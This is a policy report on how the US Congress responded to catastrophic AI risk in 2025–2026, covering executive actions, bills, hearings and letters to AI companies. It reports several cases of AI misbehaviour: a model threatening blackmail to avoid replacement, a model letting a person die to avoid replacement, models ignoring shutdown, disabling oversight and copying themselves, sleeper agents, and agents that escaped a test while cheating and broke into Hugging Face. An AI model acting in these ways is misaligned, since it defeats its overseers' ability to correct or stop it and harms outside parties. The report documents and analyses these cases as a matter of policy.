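# Bipartisan Concern in the US Congress about Catastrophic AI Risk, 2025–2026

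## What the executive branch gave up in 2025, and how Congress can act

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or damage on a national scale. Members of the US Congress who worry about it mostly focus on two dangers. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or operators and they cannot readily correct or stop it. The other is weaponization, in which an adversary or criminal uses AI to carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Both concerns are mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a few companies can build.

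During the 119th Congress, which runs from January 2025 to January 2027, Republicans and Democrats raised these dangers in hearings, letters and bills while the executive branch under President Donald Trump was dropping much of the previous administration's AI safety policy. Yet by early December 2026, with only weeks left, Congress had passed none of the stand-alone bills on the subject. This may be because the concern was shallow, or because Congress finds it hard to pass almost anything. Judging between these explanations requires some background on what the White House gave up, what Congress had already tried and how a proposal becomes law.

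### The change of course in 2025

Before 2025, federal policy on frontier models rested mainly on *EO 14110*, an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defense. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report to the Commerce Department. The compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which a rule applies) was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a model.

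Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on a few specific abilities, including making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. The first two are weaponization concerns, and self-replication is a loss-of-control concern. Section 4.2 required only disclosure and gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release.

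President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 items rescinded in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), on subjects as varied as climate policy and the order of succession at the Treasury. The document's stated purpose does not mention AI. The White House gave a reason three days later in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with this policy. It also called for an action plan within 180 days.

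In June the change reached the government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had set it up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations (structured tests of models for dangerous abilities), and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include loss of control, although "such as" allows for other risks.

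The promised plan, which AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), appeared on July 23, 2025. Much of it aims to remove rules. It proposes steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, and reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations for theories of liability that might burden AI companies. But it also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, and it puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives dangers. It says the inner workings of these systems "are poorly understood", and recommends a defense research program on interpretability and control. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January 2026 hearing, explains "AI control"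 as making sure that AI systems remain in human control, so the administration's policy still included loss of control as a research topic.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. But MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards, said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, listed the section on frontier model evaluations first among the plan's promising recommendations.

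Later events mostly support MacKenzie and Bullock on the testing itself, which has continued. The institute signed agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI kept them after renegotiating them to fit the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST does not say how many of these evaluations took place before the renaming.

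The executive branch retreated more clearly on mandatory reporting and AI safety than on testing for weapons risks, where "retreat" is too strong a word. Companies no longer had a legal duty to report, so the government lost its leverage over any that preferred not to cooperate. A June 2026 executive order on frontier models also relied on voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. These changes set back people worried mainly about loss of control more than those worried mainly about bioterrorism.

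Biden's reporting rule lasted less than 15 months. A president can cancel a predecessor's orders, so a requirement meant to outlast an administration has to come from Congress.

### What Congress had tried by the end of 2024

Congress had been studying the subject for more than a year when Trump returned to office. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Company executives, academics and labor leaders briefed senators in sessions closed to the press. One session dealt with alignment and doomsday scenarios. In May 2024 the four senators published a policy roadmap that left committees to write the legislation. The forums are good evidence of curiosity in both parties, but it is hard to infer from them what anyone was ready to enact.

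In April 2024 a second group of senators sent Schumer's group a more specific plan, for federal oversight of frontier models. They were the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, presented the plan as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks, which it listed as biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, joined the four senators in turning the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which added radiological weapons to the list.

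It would have gone well beyond Biden's order. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official, and used the same main threshold of 10^26 operations. The office would first establish how far a person could get toward, say, a chemical weapon without a frontier model, then design an evaluation to measure how much a model added to that baseline. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to run the evaluation and submit the results. The office could open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model would carry up to ten years in prison, and other violations would carry fines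 of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also have imposed cybersecurity standards on developers and required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers.

Despite that severity, the bill was narrow, and its binding parts were aimed at weaponization. One clause barred the office from requiring tests for anything except the five listed risks, so the office could not have made a developer test whether a model deceives its operators or resists correction. The bill defined "deploy" as giving people outside the company access to a model, so a model used only internally would not have been reviewed. The office would have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years and report to Congress, and that study could have included loss of control.

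Another Senate proposal that year did address loss of control. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), recorded in the AGORA archive and sponsored by Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, would have directed the Energy Department to catalogue and reduce AI risks relevant to its missions. These included AI that deceives a human operator and AI that acts autonomously "in ways that conflict with human intentions". But the risk program gave the department no power to block a company's releases. The two 2024 proposals therefore offered binding powers to address weapons risks but only research on loss of control.

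The House moved more cautiously. Its AI task force, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, issued 89 recommendations in December 2024. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee later noted that many of them line up with the Trump administration's plan. Earlier in 2024, the committee had approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have given a center much like CAISI a basis in law.

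None of these bills became law. The Romney group introduced theirs on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired. The Senate referred it to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, where it stayed. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists introduction as the only action. The bill had no realistic prospect of passing in the time left, as its sponsors surely knew, and is best read as a draft for a later Congress.

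### How a proposal becomes law

Any member can introduce a bill, alone or with cosponsors. The chamber then refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether the bill gets a hearing or a markup, the session at which the committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills get neither and die without a vote.

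A bill that clears its committee still needs time on the floor, which party leaders largely control. In the House, a united majority can pass a bill without votes from the other party. But in the Senate, debate on most bills can continue indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Republicans won 53 seats for the 119th Congress, so a bill that all of them supported still needed seven more votes, and one that divided them needed more Democrats. Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote rule through reconciliation, but only for provisions that change federal spending or revenue. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried this route in 2025. Both chambers must approve the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

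One way around the queue is unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill in moments, without a roll call, if no senator objects. The procedure gives weak evidence of opinion in the chamber, since a blocked request shows only the views of the senator who asked and the senator who objected, and a successful one leaves no list of supporters.

The other shortcut is to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Congress's main AI research law, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, came out of the House science committee and became law in January 2021 as part of that year's NDAA, which Congress enacted over President Trump's veto. The veto was unrelated to AI, and the defense bill was very long, so a member's vote to override doesn't necessarily show support for the bill's AI sections.

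The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) cautions that the process is rarely predictable and that many bills do not follow the textbook sequence. When the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, every bill that has not passed both chambers expires, however many cosponsors it has. Its sponsor must then reintroduce it in the next Congress and start over in committee.

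### What a remark, a bill and a vote are worth as evidence

What a member of Congress risks or gives up by taking an action is a better guide to how much they care than what they say or whether their bills pass. Many bills die for reasons unrelated to their merits, so a bill's failure is poor evidence that members did not care.

A remark at a hearing carries little political risk, because a member who warns of human extinction can still vote against AI regulation. The remark does show that the member knows of the danger and sees no great harm in mentioning it publicly. Signing a letter to a company is slightly riskier, since the company may resent it.

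Introducing a bill takes somewhat more effort and political risk, because the sponsor has to choose an agency, a threshold and a penalty, and opponents and donors can read the result. Bill texts are therefore the best evidence of what members would have the government do and which dangers they have in mind, as the Romney bill's list of five risks shows. They are weaker evidence of resolve, because members risk little by sponsoring a bill that will never reach the floor, and even less by cosponsoring one.

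A recorded vote is the biggest commitment a member can make alone, because it puts the member permanently and publicly on one side, sometimes against party leaders or the president. Enacting a law takes even more, since a coalition has to use floor time and bargaining power that it could have used elsewhere. But a lopsided vote may carry no political risk for anyone, and a vote on a whole defense bill is almost no evidence of a member's position on one provision inside it.

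## What members and witnesses said at hearings

Hearings provide evidence of members' concerns beyond what they say. The chair picks the subject and most of the witnesses, each member decides how to use about five minutes, and the transcript shows whether anyone follows up on an alarming answer. One of the most revealing hearings on loss of control over AI took place on June 25, 2025, in a House committee set up to deal with China.

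### The China committee's hearing of June 25, 2025

The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot mark up bills. Its notice, House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), announced a hearing on how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI. According to the transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the committee's chair, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened by speaking of a new Cold War, smuggled chips, and his Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips.

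Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, also spent much of his opening statement on China. He showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and attacked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for sending Americans' data to the CCP. Then he played a clip from *The Matrix* and told his colleagues that they had just watched people fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called this army a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. In his next sentence he returned to China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate AGI that would lead to surveillance and suppression of Americans. This is a different danger from the one in the clip, because an AGI that spies for Beijing is still under someone's control.

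Krishnamoorthi nevertheless said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until "we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. Taken literally, this went further than President Biden's reporting rule, but he named no agency, test or penalty. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody yet knows how to give such a system human values. Until someone does, such a law would either ban AGI or let companies comply by declaring good intentions, depending on who wrote the test.

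Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued to the committee that the United States is in two races with China. One is for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge, and it resembles earlier races between great powers. The other is toward superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. He described it as "humanity against time", because people may lose control of very advanced systems. A country can win the commercial race by being faster, but reaching superintelligence first is no help if the country cannot control what it has built.

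Beall's recommendations covered both races. He wanted tighter protection of American chips and technology, faster adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, and preparation for systems that might arrive before anyone was ready. As a first step in preparing, he urged Congress to set up a classified program to test AI for "loss of control risk and weaponization risk". He said members needed data on what these systems could do to make informed choices. Later in 2025, a Senate bill proposed a similar program, run by the Energy Department.

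His written statement, Beall (2025), is starker than his speech. It describes a race to superintelligence that "cannot be won – only survived" and raises the possibility of a treaty with China. He left both out of the speech, changed "existential crisis" to "crisis", and proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing only if powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. The classified testing program appears only in the speech. He may have judged that members were more open to a testing program than to arms control, or he may have made the cuts to fit his five minutes.

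Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told members that winning the AI race with China was necessary but not enough. He had told Semafor (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025) that America would have "a whole pile of other work" to do. Clark distinguished misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from accidents, in which AI does things its creators did not intend.

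His example of an accident came from a safety test. Anthropic had told its most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, to act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly in tests, but that Anthropic had set up an extreme situation and did not yet see this behavior in the real world. The test shows that a model can act against its operators when researchers give it a motive and an opportunity, but it does not measure how often that would happen in ordinary use.

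Clark asked Congress to invest in federal testing through CAISI, the Commerce Department center, and to have it cover risks "like the blackmail example" as well as national security. The request was pointed because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions to CAISI three weeks earlier had not included loss of control among their examples. In *Questions for the Record*, written answers submitted that September, Clark (2025) also urged Congress to authorize CAISI permanently so that a later administration could not close it without Congress.

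The addendum to Clark's prepared statement, in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), gives figures on weaponization that complicate the hearing's theme. Anthropic asked the latest version of DeepSeek's R1 model and two Claude models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. R1 refused four, and the Claude models refused 13 and 12. But in a set of evaluations on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the DeepSeek model scored about 22 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. So the Chinese model was more willing to help but generally less capable than the American one, and the Claude models still answered about half of the 24 questions.

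Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, later wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. In his reply, Clark repeated the counts without correcting her and said that the R1 models did not create materially new national security risks. Given these counts, the more serious weapons risk in mid-2025 was arguably that someone would steal a leading American model or get around its safeguards. Clark's company competes with DeepSeek, and he had little reason to emphasize that risk.

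### How members used their time

Of the fourteen members who asked questions, four raised loss of control directly: the Democrats Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda, and the Republicans Neal Dunn and Nathaniel Moran. Krishnamoorthi asked about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI named Alex could let a man named Kyle die to avoid being replaced. Clark talked about extreme circumstances and edge cases, then answered yes when Krishnamoorthi pushed him for a yes or no.

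Dunn, from Florida, had read about the blackmail test in Clark's own newsletter. The idea that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data disturbed him, and he asked whether he should be worried and, if not, why not. Clark said he shouldn't worry, because American companies do this research, publish it and increasingly work on it with the government. He then suggested studying Chinese models for the same behavior. Dunn asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for six months and then change. Clark said that developers can build such "sleeper agents", and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check whether a single model was one. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

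Publishing a test result tells people about a fault without fixing it, a weakness in Clark's answer that *Congress Asks Better Questions* also points out. Dunn had asked about his own computer and Clark answered about foreign ones, so Clark did at least as much as Dunn to turn the conversation toward China.

Moran, a Texas Republican, said that a programmer writes each rule in older software, while an AI system in effect writes its own. His understanding was that such systems would soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how America could harness this capability while keeping it from China. Clark answered that nobody would want a system that very occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. He added that a country that neglected this problem would lose the race.

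Moran asked what red line America could not allow the Chinese to cross. Beall said it was the point where an AI system could build its own successors, and that government had to get involved in testing at that point. That line would apply to American companies as much as Chinese ones. Moran said he absolutely agreed and added that "we have to win this race", but he didn't say what the government should do if an American company reached the line first.

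Tokuda, from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether that could harm everyone even if the United States managed its own safely. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. This was Beall's second race with almost no emphasis on national rivalry. She had spent most of her time on agency budgets and the costs of AI infrastructure, so she had to ask for written replies. Clark's *Questions for the Record* contains answers to Stevens and to Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, but none to Tokuda.

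Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that what the committee had heard "has scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked whether it was risky to put data centers abroad. He had taken the warnings mainly as a reason to win, which would require computing power. Next he asked whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have airbags and seat belts, and said that so far he saw no trade-off. Johnson wanted to believe him but turned to the third witness, the defense strategist Thomas Mahnken, who said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" reduce speed. The Fox Business headline *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* referred to the same trade-off.

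Johnson's remark illustrates why fear expressed at a hearing is poor evidence of how a member will vote. A frightened member might support mandatory testing, or might oppose anything that could let China catch up. Democrats were divided in the same way. Ritchie Torres of New York called for pursuing AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and expected that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for the rest of the world. He saw superintelligence as a prize, even though he had just heard Beall describe it as a hazard. Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries do with AI "at the extremes", and Mahnken told him that the world was very far from such an agreement.

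Focusing on China helped some Republicans talk about loss of control. They could treat the danger as a security threat from an adversary, a familiar subject that implied no criticism of American companies or of President Trump's policy. Beall encouraged this. When Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, spoke of China trying to "weaponize" American innovation, he thanked her for choosing that word over "misuse".

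Hinson had asked Clark how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, given that members of its team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and in the Biden administration. Clark replied that the company had the simple goal of winning the race and making reliable technology. If talking about catastrophe draws questions like Hinson's, witnesses have reason to talk about China instead, and what they emphasize may not reflect what they believe.

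The frame also limited what people proposed. Moolenaar asked about smuggling, export controls and immigration, but not about loss of control. Several other members used their time on energy, jobs or Chinese technology companies. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark, a co-founder of a company known for its safety warnings, thought it was too early for that and wanted government and industry to agree on tests first, ideally within a year.

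Observers who followed the issue closely were still impressed. The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington is waking up to AGI*, described a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", but is itself less enthusiastic, describing most of the talk as rhetoric about democracy, authoritarianism and winning. The transcript supports both judgments. The four questioners were a minority of the 14, but they came from both parties, and a Republican chair had given two of the three witness seats to people who warned about systems acting against human intentions.

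### The Oversight Committee, with and without China

A Republican had raised the same safety tests nearly three weeks earlier, on June 5, 2025, when the full House Oversight Committee met to discuss how federal agencies use AI. Much of that hearing, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concerned Elon Musk and his cost-cutting team at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Democrats accused of feeding Americans' private data into AI systems. Democrats moved to subpoena Musk before the witnesses had spoken.

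Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, cited the research groups Palisade Research and Apollo Research and listed tests in which models had ignored shutdown commands, disabled oversight mechanisms or copied themselves to another server. He also mentioned the blackmail test. He agreed that America had to win the race, but said he could not believe that the committee was urging agencies to adopt AI, even in nuclear security, while these problems remained unsolved. He wanted proof that the systems worked "before we hand this thing the nuclear codes".

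None of the witnesses had come to discuss such tests. Linda Miller, who ran the company TrackLight, recommended the responsible-AI frameworks that government auditors had published, under which agencies would at least take the concerns into consideration. Perry said the matter was "beyond consideration", had an Apollo report entered into the record, and ran out of time. The next questioner, the Washington Democrat Emily Randall, said he had mentioned some important reasons for caution, then turned to DOGE.

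Perry mentioned Chinese propaganda in AI training data, but he complained mainly about American models in American agencies, so a Republican did not need a hearing on China to talk about loss of control. His demand was more concrete than most of what members asked for on June 25, but it concerned what the government should refuse to use. It would have put no duty on a company that kept its models out of federal agencies.

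On September 10, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on the administration's AI Action Plan. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, used the hearing to promote a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The agenda was about removing obstacles to AI, and catastrophic risk was at most a side issue.

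A week later an Oversight subcommittee met to discuss the future of AI, and this time the main warning about superintelligence came from a witness on the right. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told members that AI systems optimized for AI research were creating "glimmers" of a feedback loop, in which AI helps to build its own successors. In the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), he says the government should monitor frontier models in real time, keep advanced chips from China, and speed up research on controlling AI and understanding its inner workings, because he thought the companies were underinvesting in that research.

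Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican chairing the hearing, asked Hammond about the "singularity", which he explained partly as the point at which AI can build its own successors. She asked what the biggest concern was once that happened. "That we lose control in some manner," he replied, either over the AI itself or because powerful capabilities spread faster than institutions could adapt. Mace took up the second possibility, imagining AI hacking every system and power grid at once, and then mentioned medical records.

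Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Burlison left out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He then compared AI to the tractor. In the second round, he asked how anyone could give values to AI when people cannot agree on what free speech means, and Hammond called this an unsolved problem. Burlison then turned to privacy and said he gets daily calls from people who want to buy his rental homes.

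When another Republican, Eli Crane of Arizona, asked what regulation would be responsible, Hammond again named monitoring, research on control, and chips. Mace opened the second round by asking about chips, including Nvidia's H20 (designed for sale to China), smuggling and the relevant bills. She then asked whether China was America's greatest threat, and did not return to monitoring or control.

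The Democrats at this hearing, Shontel Brown of Ohio and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, asked mainly about lost jobs and bias. The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, said that she was "far more skeptical" of AGI and of existential threats in the foreseeable future. She wanted Congress to deal first with fraud, discrimination and privacy, since attention to speculative dangers could crowd out harms that were already happening. Her testimony also shows that Democratic support for regulating AI did not necessarily come from fear of catastrophe.

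### From safety tests to real attacks and stolen technology

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published a report on what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. *The Wall Street Journal* attributed the campaign to Chinese hackers using Anthropic's own AI. Less than two weeks later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to testify. The letter describes attempts against about 30 targets, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Several succeeded before Anthropic disrupted the campaign.

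In this case, people directed the AI and used it as a weapon, though the result was well short of a catastrophe. Such a case is easier for a committee to handle than a laboratory test of blackmail. It had victims and a foreign culprit, and it fell within the committee's existing responsibility for cybersecurity. Members could also take an interest in it without accepting a forecast about superintelligence.

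Hearings on China continued to focus on technology and theft. In December, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, cited Xi Jinping's admission that China was short of key AI technologies. In January 2026, a witness told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that myths were leading American policymakers toward a losing path. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies published the testimony as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026).

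The select committee returned to AI on April 16, 2026, with a hearing that *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* lists as "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The title shows that the committee's leaders were focused on China taking the American lead in AI. Alperovitch began *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) by telling members that they were in a race whose stakes could not be higher. He meant a single race, which the country with the best models and infrastructure would win.

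At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026, former officials asked for more resources to protect American AI companies from foreign spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Better protection would reduce catastrophic risk, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a stolen model. But a member can support it purely to stay ahead of China, so that support is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

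AI came up again at an Oversight roundtable in April 2026 and a House cybersecurity hearing in June, and in July Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for federal testing of AI. By then government testing had become the most common request from people who took these risks seriously. At hearings chaired by Republicans, Beall, Clark and Hammond had all asked for some form of testing or monitoring. The request was easy to agree with while it stayed voluntary or vague. Khanna's question of whether a company should be able to refuse testing would divide members, but no one at a hearing had to vote on it.

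## Letters and investigations aimed at AI companies

Any member of Congress can question a company by letter, on any subject and with any deadline, without holding a hearing or passing a law. A letter has no legal force, so a company that ignores one risks little more than bad publicity and the member's displeasure.

The chair of a committee or subcommittee can also open an investigation. This usually begins with a letter too, but the chair has staff to pursue it and can call a hearing. Knowingly giving false answers may be a crime. The strongest tool is a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. This power belongs to committees and subcommittees, not to individual members. Each committee's rules determine whether the chair can issue a subpoena alone or needs a majority vote or the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Minority members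 usually cannot compel testimony or documents by themselves, so the Democrats who wanted to subpoena Elon Musk in June 2025 had to ask a Republican-controlled committee to vote on it.

### The letters of 2025

Members' letters to AI companies in 2025 do not seem to have focused mainly on catastrophic risk, and some of the sternest were about children. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had any tools to verify users' ages (Cassidy, 2025). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded documents from several companies about chatbots that he said posed "a grave harm to children" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Chuck Grassley had written to OpenAI in 2024 about employees' freedom to report dangers.

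House Homeland Security Committee chair Andrew Garbarino and fellow Republicans Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei in November 2025, asking him to testify about the Chinese hacking campaign. They also wrote to the heads of Google Cloud and the security company Quantum Xchange, as Briefly's *Anthropic CEO called to testify before Congress about Chinese AI cyberattack* reported. They wanted to know how hostile governments could weaponize AI and how defenders could use it. Anthropic had exposed the campaign itself, so it could discuss this fairly comfortably.

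The letters apparently led to a joint hearing of two subcommittees, recorded in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*. The letters did not produce an agreed policy. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, which seems to describe the same hearing, reported that members of both parties were still figuring out how regulating AI threats would work. Brecheen called the hearing an "exploratory exercise" for members who were not experts.

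### The Hugging Face incident and the first letters

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The agents had apparently been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI took days to notice.

The Hugging Face incident was harder to dismiss than the cases members had discussed in 2025 because it was a real loss of control, though far short of a catastrophe. Models had acted against their developer's intentions outside the laboratory and harmed another company. In the earlier cases, researchers had staged the blackmail test, and people had directed the Chinese hacking campaign.

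Two days after the disclosure, House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The next week, the chair and ranking member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, Ogles and Illinois Democrat Delia Ramirez, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they worried that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had apparently not detected the activity in real time. They also pointed out that safeguards can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack. They asked for a briefing but set no deadline and listed no questions, and said they looked forward to working with industry.

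A letter from House Democrats on August 10 was much tougher. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 28 colleagues sent Altman 23 questions, many with several parts, and asked him to publish the logs of the incident. They asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether any model had tried to undermine the company's ability to control future models, and whether OpenAI would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had safeguards to prevent a repeat of the incident. These questions are central to the loss-of-control problem, which suggests that the members had studied the subject or had expert help.

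Ramirez also signed this letter, ten days after her mild joint letter with Ogles. The joint letter therefore probably reflects what the two could agree on, not everything she wanted to ask. Suhas Subramanyam, who had focused on jobs and bias at the September 2025 hearing, signed too, so the incident seems to have interested some members who previously had other priorities.

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. It referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post and published reports, including an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" and listed nine matters still unanswered. OpenAI had not given the number of earlier unauthorized connections to the internet, although a footnote in its reply acknowledged activity in May and June. It also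 had not named any law enforcement or government agency that it had told about the incident. Casar set a new deadline of September 15.

OpenAI had a reasonable objection to publishing complete logs, which could contain stolen data or help someone repeat the attack. That objection does not explain why the company would not count the earlier incidents or say whether it had informed the authorities. The published reports still gave Congress a good deal of information. Casar used them to point out that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the company had let its tests continue both times. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to those reports, because journalists and state officials were also pressing the company.

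Common Dreams reported that Casar and 18 other Democrats, who could not schedule hearings themselves, separately asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies.

### A complaint about the government's own reviews

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Trump administration on August 4 with four other Democratic senators: Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff. Their letter, which Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), cited the Hugging Face incident but mostly concerned what the government had done to Anthropic in June.

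On June 12 the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without publicly explaining the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models worldwide within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30, after private negotiations. The senators later learned of a narrow "jailbreak finding", meaning someone had found a way around the models' safeguards.

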